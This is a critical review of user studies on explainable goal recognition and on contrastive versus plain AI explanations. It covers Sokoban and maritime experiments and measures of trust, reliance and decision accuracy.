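The edit only brings g1 level with g2, so a test that checks whether the model now answers "g1" could reject a good reason. Comparing the model's scores for g1 and g2 before and after the edit would be better. Rastogi's findings suggest two controls: adding an irrelevant detail to the description of g1, and adding the same detail to the description of g3.

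Observed actions are harder to edit than profiles, because each action has to be possible after the ones before it. If the agent goes up to cell 14, it can't make its next move from cell 24, so the tester has to stop the sequence there or write a new continuation. Otherwise, the model may react to the impossible sequence instead of the changed move. Gusmão and colleagues saw this when actions were missing from the sequence. Qwen 3.5 once labeled the sequence impossible and did not continue, and GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score.

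## Do these explanations help people judge an inferred goal?

XGR often cites the same actions as the three annotators did, but this doesn't show that its explanations help people. Alshehri and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which people judged an agent's goal with or without XGR's explanations. One used Sokoban, and the other simulated the work of a maritime control centre.

### Predicting a Sokoban player's goal

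The Sokoban experiment included 65 people, after five of the 70 recruited online were excluded for not paying attention. Participants practised on two clips, then watched six more, each ten seconds long, of a player trying to deliver boxes. After each clip, they saw what the recogniser had inferred and predicted the player's goal themselves. One group of 33 saw only the recogniser's output, while the other 32 also saw XGR's answers to "why?" and "why not?", written as ordinary sentences on an annotated picture of the clip's last frame. Participants gained a point for each correct prediction and lost a point for each wrong one.

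The group with explanations scored significantly higher (p = 0.03, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the explanations had no effect). It is hard to say how much higher, because Alshehri and colleagues show the scores in a chart but don't state the averages. The result was borderline when they first reported it in a March 2023 preprint, with 60 participants and a p-value of 0.05. In the abstract of the version published that July, they reported 40 participants.

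They treat the score as a measure of how well people understood the agent. But the recogniser's answer was on the screen, so anyone who copied it would have scored well whenever it was right. They don't report how often it was right. The preprint even uses the gap between the participants' scores and the recogniser's as a measure of trust. A higher score could mean that the explanations helped people understand the player, or only that they made people more willing to accept the recogniser's answer.

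Participants also rated four aspects of their trust in the recogniser, namely how confident they felt in it and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. The group with explanations gave significantly higher ratings for reliability (p = 0.03) and safety (p = 0.02). Alshehri and colleagues call the differences in confidence (p = 0.10) and predictability (p = 0.18) marginally significant, which overstates the evidence, especially for predictability. Running four tests also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. Holm's method, a standard correction for this, would raise the smallest p-value from 0.02 to 0.08, and none of the differences would then be significant.

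The researchers hypothesised that understanding a recogniser better makes people trust it more. They compared the two groups' trust but did not test whether the people who predicted best also trusted the recogniser most.

People who saw the explanations rated them highly, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100 for understanding, satisfaction, detail and completeness. But there were no ratings of other explanations to compare these with.

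Everyone in the second group received both answers, so the experiment can't show whether "why?" or "why not?" helped more. It also can't show that the choice of actions mattered, because a picture with a few randomly chosen moves marked on it might have helped people who had just watched a ten-second clip.

### Judging a vessel

The maritime experiment was larger and separated some of these effects. Alshehri and colleagues recruited 290 people online, not selected for experience at sea, and kept 280. After three training scenarios, each participant judged eight more in random order. Each scenario was a still image of a tracking display, with a line showing the path of a vessel heading to one of three ports. One scenario had two vessels.

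The vessel might have entered an area closed to fishing, avoided an area where vessels must report to the authorities, or switched off its tracking signal. A lost signal could also have an innocent cause, such as bad weather or weak coverage. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely the vessel was to be heading for each port, and how necessary it was for the Coast Guard to intercept it.

There were four groups:

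| Group | People | Recogniser's output | Observed actions cited for "why?" and "why not?" | Counterfactual actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70 | No | No | No |
| Recogniser only | 69 | Yes | No | No |
| Markers | 72 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Markers and actions | 69 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the grid example had been one of the scenarios, both explanation groups would have read that the goal was not g1 because the agent moved right from cell 23. Only the last group would also have read that the agent would have moved up from there if its goal had been g1.

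In the procedure Alshehri and colleagues describe, both explanation groups had answers to both "why?" and "why not?", even though the third group's explanations are described as containing observational markers only. The comparison between the two groups therefore isolates the effect of adding a counterfactual action. It does not compare why-not explanations with why explanations, which would require one group with only the answer to "why?" and another with only the answer to "why not?".

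Even the effect of the counterfactual action could have more than one cause. People who learn where a vessel bound for another port would have turned learn about the routes as well as the recogniser's reasons. Knowing more about the routes could improve their judgment even if they ignored the recogniser.

### Scoring a probability

A participant who thinks one port is slightly more likely than another should not get the same score as one who is certain. Alshehri and colleagues therefore used the Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities is from what turned out to be true:

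Brier score = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the participant gave to port i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true destination and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose a participant's ratings, converted to probabilities, are 70%, 20% and 10%:

| True destination | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First port | 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 0.14 |
| Second port | 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² | 1.14 |
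| Third port | 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² | 1.34 |

Someone who gave each port a third would score 0.67 whatever the answer. A participant who was certain and right would score 0, and one who was certain and wrong would score 2. (The 2024 paper at one point describes 0 as the worst score and 1 as the best, but its results treat lower scores as better.)

### Where was the vessel going?

For destinations, people who saw only the recogniser's output were significantly less accurate than people who had no aid (p = 0.002). The group with markers and counterfactual actions was significantly more accurate than the recogniser-only group (p < 0.001), but not clearly more accurate than the group with no aid (p = 0.1).

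Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the full explanations lead to more accurate decisions. This is true for people who will see the recogniser's output anyway. But for an organisation deciding whether to install a recogniser, the relevant comparison is with no aid, and the evidence from that comparison is weak. The explanations may have done little more than make up for the harm the recogniser caused.

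That harm presumably depends on how often the recogniser was wrong, which the paper does not report. Alshehri and colleagues had it fail in half of the tasks in their later maritime experiment. If it failed as often in the earlier experiment, it is not surprising that people did better without it.

The written results compare how much the two explanation groups relied on the recogniser, but not how accurate they were. Comparing accuracy would have been the most direct test of the counterfactual action.

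### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Like Buçinca and colleagues, Alshehri and colleagues measured overreliance. They also measured underreliance, which is rejecting the recogniser's answer when it is right, and calculated the two as follows:

- overreliance = the person's wrong decisions when the recogniser was wrong ÷ all cases in which the recogniser was wrong
- underreliance = the person's wrong decisions when the recogniser was right ÷ all cases in which the recogniser was right

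If the recogniser is right about five vessels and wrong about three, a participant who misjudges one of the five and two of the three has an underreliance of 20% and an overreliance of 67%.

The overreliance formula, as printed, is a little too broad when there are three ports. If the recogniser predicts the first port, the participant chooses the second, and the vessel is heading for the third, the formula counts this as overreliance even though the participant rejected the recogniser's answer.

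The results for destinations were:

| Comparison | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Markers against recogniser only | Higher with markers (p = 0.02) | No significant difference |
| Markers and actions against markers | Lower with actions (p = 0.03) | Lower with actions (p < 0.001) |
| Markers and actions against recogniser only | No significant difference | Lower with markers and actions (p < 0.001) |

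Markers without counterfactual actions led people to accept more of the recogniser's wrong answers but no more of its correct ones. Adding the counterfactual actions removed this increase in overreliance and also reduced underreliance.

Alshehri and colleagues accept their hypothesis that the full explanations make people's reliance more appropriate, but the explanations reduced overreliance only relative to the markers group. Compared with the recogniser alone, they helped people accept more of its correct answers but did not measurably help them reject its wrong ones. The benefit therefore depends on the recogniser usually being right.

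The explanation groups may have differed because a marker is easier to check against the map when it comes with a counterfactual action. But if people had done much of this checking, they should have caught more errors than the recogniser-only group, and there is no clear sign that they did. XGR's answers also all support the recogniser's conclusion, a limitation that Alshehri and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper.

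Alshehri and colleagues blame overreliance for the drop in people's accuracy caused by the recogniser's output. Their reliance results do not fully explain this drop, because they cover only the three groups that saw the output. To test the idea, they would need to know how often the group with no aid misjudged the vessels that the recogniser misjudged.

### Whether to send the Coast Guard

Neither the recogniser nor the explanations made any detectable difference to the decision about the Coast Guard, which is the one with consequences. The four groups' Brier scores were almost indistinguishable (p = 0.98). Overreliance (p = 0.35) and underreliance (p = 0.50) did not differ significantly among the three groups that saw the recogniser's output.

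The explanations may still have had a small effect. A large one is unlikely, because Alshehri and colleagues chose the number of participants to give them an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect.

The researchers suggest that the task was too demanding. Participants had to consider closed areas, surveillance areas and lost signals together, and some finished so quickly that they may have given up. The researchers also concede that the explanations may not have suited the decision.

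That last possibility deserves more weight than they give it. XGR explains why the recogniser inferred a particular goal, such as concealing the vessel's activities. Participants read in their instructions that illegal activity was much more likely when the recogniser gave high probabilities to several suspicious intentions at once. Deciding whether to intercept therefore meant combining several inferences, and explaining each one separately gives little help with that. An officer might understand why the system inferred concealment and still not know whether concealment alone justifies sending a boat.

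The recogniser's output did not affect this decision either. This makes the result for the explanations less surprising, because explaining the recogniser's conclusions could do little to improve a decision that the conclusions themselves did not affect.

Alshehri and colleagues state in the abstract of the journal version that XGR significantly improves decision-making compared with the baselines, but this claim applies only to the destination task.

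### Time, trust and satisfaction

Both explanation groups took significantly longer than both of the other groups (p < 0.001), presumably because they had more to read. Alshehri and colleagues had expected the explanations to make people faster. The group that saw counterfactual actions as well as markers had better results than the group that saw only markers, and did not take significantly longer (p = 0.15).

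People who took longer tended to judge destinations slightly better. The correlation between time and Brier score was −0.18 in the markers group, −0.16 with counterfactual actions and −0.10 with the recogniser alone. It was not significant in the group with no aid. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that people need enough time to process the information, but the correlations are weak and may arise because careful people are both slower and more accurate.

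The correlations are also less certain than they look. The published confidence intervals fit a calculation with about 560 data points per group, which is eight answers from each of about 70 people, counted as if every answer came from a different person. If the accuracy tests were calculated the same way, their p-values are probably too small.

Markers alone did not significantly change any of the four trust ratings compared with the recogniser only. With counterfactual actions, all four ratings were significantly higher than with the recogniser only, and all but reliability (p = 0.06) were significantly higher than with markers alone.

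People's reported trust did not always match their behaviour. The markers group made more mistakes by following the recogniser than the recogniser-only group did, but did not report trusting it more, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the difference.

Satisfaction ratings would have been no better as a guide. The two explanation groups gave these averages out of 100:

| Rating | Markers | Markers and actions | p-value |
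|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 69.2 | 73.6 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction | 65.8 | 69.6 | 0.31 |
| Sufficient detail | 67.3 | 71.0 | 0.34 |
| Completeness | 64.2 | 67.5 | 0.24 |

People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, and none of the differences in satisfaction is significant, so the discussion in the 2024 paper overstates the result when it says that users preferred counterfactual explanations. However, one kind led to significantly fewer mistakes in relying on the recogniser.

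### The reasons participants gave

In the last scenario, participants also justified their decisions in their own words, giving 244 usable answers. In every group, people mainly cited the evidence they considered most important for their conclusion. Both explanation groups cited evidence against a rejected goal more often than the other groups. This suggests that the markers were enough to make people think about the alternatives, even without counterfactual actions, but Alshehri and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference.

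Participants who had seen the recogniser's output often began by saying whether they agreed with it. One person in the recogniser-only group wanted to intercept a vessel because the probability that it was hiding something was above 50%. Someone who had seen the full explanations decided against interception after noticing that the system had treated it as certain that a vessel had entered a prohibited area, when the vessel had avoided it. Explanations ought to help in this way, but the display showed both the vessel's path and the prohibited areas, so a careful participant could have found the error without an explanation.

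## Do contrastive explanations serve people better than plain ones?

Everyone in Alshehri and colleagues' experiments who saw an answer to "why?" also saw one to "why not?", so the results can't show which form helps more. Other researchers have compared plain and contrastive explanations directly and got conflicting results, mostly with systems that explained their own decisions rather than an inferred goal. Some of these researchers measured which explanation people liked, while others measured how well people understood the system, how much they trusted it, or how good their decisions were. A form that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

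### Why answers and why-not answers

In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami made one of the earliest comparisons of contrastive and plain explanations, with 211 participants. Their system was a decision tree, which reaches a conclusion by checking conditions one after another along a path through the tree. Each group of participants saw examples of the system at work with a different kind of explanation, then took a test of how well they understood the system.

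The answer to "why?" gave the conditions on the path the system had followed. The answer to "why not?" described a path that would have led to the other conclusion. A tree may have several such paths, and the answer covered only the one nearest to the actual case.

In one experiment, people who saw plain explanations, which answered "why?", understood the system better and trusted it more. People who saw contrastive explanations, which answered "why not?", performed adequately but understood the system less well than the "why?" group. Researchers often cite the experiment as support for both kinds of explanation despite this difference.

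The restriction to the nearest path may be partly responsible. Suppose a patrol's decision tree infers illegal fishing in two situations: when a vessel moves slowly inside a closed area, and when it switches off its tracking signal at night near the edge of one. A vessel then crosses the closed area at a steady speed, in daylight, with its signal on. An officer who asks "why not illegal fishing?" learns that the tree would have inferred illegal fishing if the vessel had been moving slowly. That answer is good for this vessel but leaves out the second situation, so the officer would still do badly in a test on the whole tree.

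### Which answer people prefer

Winikoff tested the answers that his method extracts from a goal-plan tree. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw the full plain answers, another saw the contrastive answers, and a third saw no explanations. At the end, all participants said which of the two answers they preferred for each scenario. Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent.

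The number of reasons in each answer can be counted from the published wording:

| What the system did | Reasons in full answer | Reasons in contrastive answer | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | 3 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1 | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | 4 | 1 | Full |
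| Drone handed over supplies | 7 | 3 | No significant preference |
| Drone flew to the depot to collect supplies | 7 | 2 | No significant preference |

Length doesn't explain these preferences. The contrastive answer was shorter every time, yet people preferred it in only two scenarios, and the two longest full answers produced no clear preference either way. (In the last scenario, opinions split into two camps.)

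The important factor seems to have been whether the short answer kept the most obvious reason. The robot mixed by hand because it had no mixer, and the contrastive answer gave that reason. In the spatula and charging station examples, the foil filtered out the reason a reader would expect, which was that the pancake was ready to flip in the first and that the battery was low in the second.

Only two of the six contrastive answers named their foil, so the other four looked to participants like short plain answers. Naming the foil did not make up for a bad one, though. The answer about the charging station named its foil, yet participants preferred the full answer more clearly there than in any other scenario.

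The groups that had seen only one kind of answer gave it similar ratings for quality, and didn't differ significantly on whether it had the right level of detail. People may need to see both answers to notice what one of them leaves out.

A larger survey found a more general preference for full answers. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), 698 people each read about one AI decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. One listed all the causes. Three were contrastive, comparing the person's situation with a hypothetical one, their own past, or that of someone who received the opposite decision. The other two compared the person with people who received the same decision.

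Overall, the complete explanation came first for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. The hypothetical comparison came second to last for sufficiency and understandability. For the loan refusal, however, people favoured the comparison with a successful applicant and the hypothetical comparison, which told applicants what job status and income would have got them the loan.

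Someone refused a loan may want to know what to change before applying again. An officer watching a vessel can't use a counterfactual that way, because the officer doesn't control the vessel. The popularity of contrastive explanations for loans is therefore weak evidence that they would be popular for inferred goals.

The survey can't separate the effect of contrast from that of length, because the contrastive explanations also contained much less information. It does show that a longer explanation can be worth the effort. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but said it helped them most to understand the decision.

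Some participants disliked all comparisons, and others objected only to comparisons with other people. The second objection matters less for a recogniser, which would compare two possible goals of a vessel rather than the user with a neighbour.

### Whether people understand the system better

People may like an explanation and still learn little from it. Celar and Byrne (2023) tested this in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, using explanations of similar length and content. In their first experiment, 177 people studied 16 decisions by an app. Some participants saw the app judge whether a drinker was over the legal limit to drive, and others saw it judge whether a chemical was safe to handle.

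Half the explanations were counterfactual, for example that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. The causal version was that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach. Participants then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases, without explanations.

People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful (p < 0.001), but their predictions were no more accurate with them (p = 0.71). Accuracy depended much more on the subject of the decision. People correctly predicted 66% of the decisions about alcohol and 56% of those about chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

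The app had only two possible answers, which limits what the experiment can show about contrast. If a driver is under the limit, the only alternative is being over it, so even the causal explanation has an obvious foil. On the grid, a user who asks "why g2?" could be comparing it with g1 or g3, so a contrastive answer could add more there than it did in this experiment.

In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) showed 101 people pictures of a self-driving car in ordinary traffic, near misses, collisions and emergencies. The captions described what the car was doing, why it was doing it, why it was not doing something else, or what would happen if it acted in a certain way. Each participant saw one type of caption and then answered 30 quiz questions without captions.

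The why-not group averaged 20.2 correct answers and the why group 17.8, a difference in overall understanding that was not significant. But the why-not group was significantly better at identifying who had broken a traffic rule (p = 0.007) and at predicting what the car would do next (p = 0.04).

The wording of the captions may have contributed to the first of these results. For near misses and collisions, the why-not captions ended by explicitly stating the relevant rule. One explained that the car couldn't continue because another vehicle had pulled out of a side road, then added that vehicles on side roads must give way. The why captions mentioned the offence but didn't state the rule as explicitly, which put the why group at a disadvantage in a quiz about rules.

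This can't be the only reason, because the why-not group also beat the why group on emergencies (p < 0.001), where both captions were supposed to contain the same two parts, the circumstances and a justification. The type of explanation mattered most in emergencies and collisions, where there is usually an obvious foil, such as driving on when the car has stopped. People probably already had that foil in mind, so a why-not caption would have answered their question.

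Participants rated the why captions higher than the why-not captions (3.8 compared with 3.3 out of 5, p = 0.048), even though the why captions led to worse answers on some tasks. Celar and Byrne's participants had also preferred one form of explanation, though it taught them no more than the other.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) asked participants to work out the preferences of an AI agent that had learned by trial and error, a task closer to goal recognition. One group saw the outcome of the agent's action beside the outcome of a different action. Another saw a reward decomposition, which splits the reward the agent expects into separate parts, and a third saw both.

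Each explanation helped people do better than guessing, but combining them helped significantly more. The contrast was weak partly because it changed only one action, which an agent can often reverse or make up for later. Similarly, an agent heading for g2 on an open grid could go up at cell 23 without losing any time. Showing that different move would reveal little about the agent's goal unless the user also learned how much time the move would add for each candidate. According to Winikoff, the explanations people preferred were again not always the most effective.

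Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, found that explanations had no significant effect on one measure of understanding. They had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw no explanations. Another saw feature importance scores, a plain form of explanation that shows how much each feature of the house contributed to the price. The other two groups saw counterfactuals, which described either a single altered house that would have received a different price or a range of such houses. Afterwards, participants tried to predict the model's prices, and no group did significantly better than any other.

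### Trust in the system

Winikoff found that people trusted both systems more if they had seen contrastive answers than if they had seen full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.04 for the drone). The group with no explanations puts this result in perspective. These are the median ratings on a five-point scale:

| System | Contrastive answers | Full answers | No explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
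| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(The medians for full answers appear the other way round in another passage of the paper, but they are lower than those for no explanations in either order.)

Neither kind of answer differed significantly from no explanation in its effect on trust. The contrastive answers may therefore have raised trust slightly, or the full ones may have lowered it slightly, and the data don't show which.

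Some evidence supports the second possibility. In the spatula and charging station scenarios, participants who had seen the full answer were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than those who had seen no explanation. Yet in the same two scenarios, people said they preferred the full answer to the contrastive one.

Winikoff suspects that long or complicated answers reduce trust. An error in the drone's full answers could also have lowered trust in the drone among people who saw them. In the last two scenarios, the drone was delivering supplies, but its full answers said it was guiding a first responder. The contrastive answers avoided this error because they didn't mention the task. The error can't explain the result for the robot, whose answers contained no such mistake.

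Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the experiment treated more trust as better. It did not test whether contrastive answers help people withhold trust from a system that is wrong. That matters for goal recognisers because, in a study by Alshehri and colleagues, adding observed actions to a recogniser's output led participants to accept more of its wrong answers, though they did not report trusting it more.

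Other measures of trust provide weaker evidence for contrastive explanations. In the driving experiment, the type of caption had no significant effect on trust, which mostly declined over the session. Röber and colleagues measured trust through behaviour, by letting people choose between the AI's price and their own. Only people who had seen ranges of counterfactual houses chose the AI's price significantly more often than people who had no explanations. Choosing it was generally sensible, because people's own estimates tended to be less accurate. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features.

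### Whether people make better decisions

In a second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 new participants to imagine that the 16 new cases were about themselves. Participants decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical, instead of predicting the app's decision. This time, their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones (p = 0.03).

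Judging by the published confidence intervals, people who had seen counterfactuals were right about 15 percentage points more often when it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points less often when it was not. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations have more effect when they include a bad outcome. The counterfactual includes the danger in safe cases ("would have been over the limit"), while the causal explanation includes it in unsafe ones.

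Alternatively, the counterfactuals may simply have made people more willing to go ahead. This would raise their score on safe cases and lower it on unsafe ones, but would not by itself explain why their overall score rose. The distinction matters because wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back have different consequences. A patrol officer who became more willing to clear any vessel might make more correct decisions overall and still miss more illegal fishing.

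The advantage also disappeared when the app was wrong. In two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, Celar and Byrne reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations. Counterfactual and causal explanations then led to equally accurate predictions and decisions. Knowing the subject helped protect people from the errors. Their own decisions agreed with the faulty app 43% of the time for alcohol, compared with 53% for chemicals. An app that is always wrong is an extreme case, but the result suggests that an experienced officer would catch more of a recogniser's mistakes than a novice would, whichever form the explanation took.

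Röber and colleagues showed people an AI model's estimate of a house's price, with or without an explanation, and asked them to estimate the true price. People given ranges of counterfactuals came significantly closer than those given no explanation. Feature importance scores (p = 0.16) and single counterfactuals (p = 0.08) did not significantly improve accuracy over no explanation.

The explanation groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations. One group beat the control group and the others narrowly failed to, which can happen even when all the explanations are about equally good. Ranges are still worth trying for inferred goals. A recogniser could give the whole stretch of water in which a turn would have been consistent with a vessel heading for port A, instead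 of a single point where it would have turned.

Explanations that improve understanding may not improve decisions. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that counterfactual images helped people identify the strategies of game-playing agents but did not help them choose the right agent for a given task. The participants were also dissatisfied with these explanations. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise task, contrastive explanations with a predicted foil improved the decisions people later made without the AI, but not the ones they made with its help.

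### Why the results conflict

The table shows how contrastive or counterfactual explanations did relative to plain ones. A dash means the experiments discussed here give no result for that outcome.

| Study | Forms compared | Preference | Understanding | Trust | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim, Dey and Avrahami | Why-not and why | – | Worse | – | – |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Why-not and why | Lower rating | Similar overall, better on rule-breaking and prediction | No significant difference | – |
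| Celar and Byrne, correct app | Counterfactual and causal | Higher rating for helpfulness, though not significantly in the second experiment | No significant difference | Broadly in line with the helpfulness ratings | Better overall, worse on unsafe cases |
| Ahn and Alikhani | Contrastive and complete | Lower overall, higher for loans | Lower (self-reported) | Lower | – |
| Winikoff | Contrastive and full | Mixed | Higher in one scenario of six (self-reported) | Higher | – |
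| Röber and colleagues | Counterfactual and feature importance | – | No significant difference | No significant difference in reliance | No significant difference |

The findings conflict partly because of how they were measured. People's ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. They rated the counterfactual explanations higher for the alcohol app, though these did not improve predictions, and the plain captions higher for the self-driving car, though these led to worse answers about who was at fault. Self-reported understanding has the same weakness, since, as Ahn and Alikhani acknowledge, what people believe they understand may differ from what they actually understand.

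Length is a less convincing explanation for people's preferences. Celar and Byrne's participants preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations of about the same length. Ahn and Alikhani's participants rated the complete explanation highest overall, although most of the alternatives contained less information. Winikoff's contrastive answers were always shorter than his full ones, but people often didn't prefer them. Length may matter more for trust, since the full answers scored worse on trust than the contrastive ones, but the two also differed in content.

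There is better evidence that the results depend on the choice of foil. Contrastive answers did well when the foil was obvious, as when a car stopped instead of driving on, and badly when the foil removed the reason people expected. But none of these experiments let participants state their own foil and then compared contrastive and plain answers to their question, so a bad result could mean either that contrastive explanations don't help or that the researchers chose the wrong foil.

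The task probably matters as well. A contrastive answer focuses on what made the difference in one case, so it suits a question such as who caused a collision. It leaves out the conditions that the fact and the foil share, which people also need when they have to learn how a whole system works. Why-not answers may have done worse in Lim, Dey and Avrahami's study because it tested people on the system as a whole. In the driving quiz, why-not captions had their clearest advantage over why captions on questions about particular incidents.

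Someone judging an inferred goal may want to understand a single case or learn a general pattern. If an officer expected the vessel to enter port A and wants to know why the recogniser ruled it out, a contrastive answer should suit the question. A trainee learning which manoeuvres generally indicate illegal fishing needs a fuller explanation, including the evidence that fits several goals equally well.

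## Should an explanation also give evidence against the system's answer?

XGR's answers to "why?" and "why not?" both support the recogniser's conclusion. Someone who suspects a mistake can ask about every goal on the list and get no evidence of one.

On the grid, XGR answers "why not g3?" with only the eighth move and its alternative. But the fifth, sixth and seventh moves were all consistent with g3, and together they raised its probability from 33% to 40%. After the eighth move it was still about 37%, so the walk as a whole made g3 more likely. A user told only about the eighth move would be unlikely to guess this.

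### Bluster and Prudence

Miller helped to create XGR, but in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) he objects to contrastive explanations as persuasive, because they support the system's recommendation and count against every alternative.

He illustrates the problem with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and leaves the decision to you. At a talk, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

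Miller models his proposal, evaluative AI, on Prudence. The system may narrow the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The person picks a hypothesis, the system supplies evidence for and against it, and the person decides. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

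He bases part of his case on Jenny Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an early guess and then looked for evidence against it. XGR doesn't help people look for evidence against the goal that the recogniser has inferred.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where people have time to explore. He concedes that it makes them do more work, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The extra work may be hardest for novices. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians contrasting explanations and found that less experienced users benefited less.

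### Evidence for and against each goal

In their 2025 paper, Alshehri and colleagues applied Miller's proposal to goal recognition. Their hypothesis-driven XGR compares each goal with all the others together:

score of g after action i = log [P(g | Oᵢ) / (1 − P(g | Oᵢ))] − log [P(g) / (1 − P(g))]

The score is the goal's current log odds minus its log odds at the start, so a negative score means the actions so far have made the goal less likely.

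In their example of the car that turns away from a park, the other candidate goals are a gas station and a supermarket. The published scores are:

| Observation | Park | Gas station | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (straight on) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (right turn) | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 (onward) | −0.56 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5 (past the turn-off for the gas station) | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
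| 6 (onward) | −0.76 | −0.11 | 0.64 |

Citing the highest score for a goal and the largest drop against it gives these explanations:

- Park: the third observation counts against it.
- Gas station: the fourth observation supports it, and the sixth counts against it.
- Supermarket: the sixth observation supports it.

For the gas station, the rule picks the sixth observation, because the score fell by 0.20 then and by 0.17 at the fifth. This choice is debatable, since the fifth observation was the first sign that the car was not going to the gas station.

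The explanation in the gas station example improves on XGR because it includes evidence for a goal the system rejected. On the grid, the same method would cite the seventh move as evidence for g3 and the eighth as evidence against it.

No evidence counts against the supermarket, because its score never fell. All the evidence comes from the recogniser's own probabilities, so a recogniser that gives the wrong goal a high probability will produce one-sided evidence for it. If the driver is going to the gas station but missed the turn-off, a user who examines all three goals will still find that the evidence favours the supermarket.

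### Testing it on vessels

Alshehri and colleagues tested the method with 275 people, on the same kind of maritime task as their earlier experiment. Participants judged six scenarios, two simple and four complex, and the recogniser was wrong in half of the tasks. One group saw XGR's answers with the probability of every goal. A second group saw them with the inferred goal but no probabilities. The third group saw evidence for and against each goal, without the recogniser's conclusion.

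The table shows how accurately the third group judged the vessel's destination, compared with each of the others:

| Scenario | Compared with XGR with probabilities | Compared with XGR without probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple) | No significant difference | Less accurate (p < 0.001) |
| 2 (simple) | No significant difference | Less accurate (p < 0.001) |
| 3 (complex) | No significant difference | Less accurate (p = 0.02) |
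| 4 (complex) | No significant difference | More accurate (p < 0.001) |
| 5 (complex) | No significant difference | More accurate (p = 0.04) |
| 6 (complex) | More accurate (p = 0.03) | More accurate (p < 0.001) |

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that their method does best in complex scenarios, but it clearly beat only the version without probabilities. Its one significant advantage over XGR with probabilities (p = 0.03) is doubtful, because the published p-values match one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would raise this one to about 0.05.

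Complexity may not be the reason for the pattern either. The third group did worse than the group without probabilities in three scenarios and better in three, as would be expected if the recogniser was right where the third group did worse and wrong where it did better. Naming a single goal helps people when that goal is correct and misleads them when it isn't. This would also explain why scenario 3, which the researchers had designed to be hard, was fairly easy. They don't say which scenarios the recogniser got wrong, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

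The reliance results fit this reading. For destinations, the third group had less overreliance than the group with probabilities (p = 0.02) and the group without them (p < 0.001), but more underreliance than either (p < 0.001 for both).

For the Coast Guard decision, the third group judged two scenarios more accurately than the group with probabilities. Compared with the group without probabilities, it did better in one scenario and worse in two.

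People who saw XGR with probabilities took about 15% longer to finish than those who saw the evidence for and against each goal. Alshehri and colleagues suspect that participants used the evidence to confirm what they already thought, without examining every option. If so, they were not looking for evidence against their own guess, which is what Miller had in mind.

Participants also found the new method less predictable than both versions of XGR. They rated XGR without probabilities as more satisfying (p = 0.05) and more sufficient in detail (p = 0.03), but the overall tests across the three groups were not significant for these ratings.

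### Hiding the answer or adding evidence

Unlike the other groups, the third group did not see the recogniser's answer but did see evidence on both sides. An earlier experiment on house prices helps to separate the effects of these two differences. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

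| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, without the prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about all three price ranges, without a prediction | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

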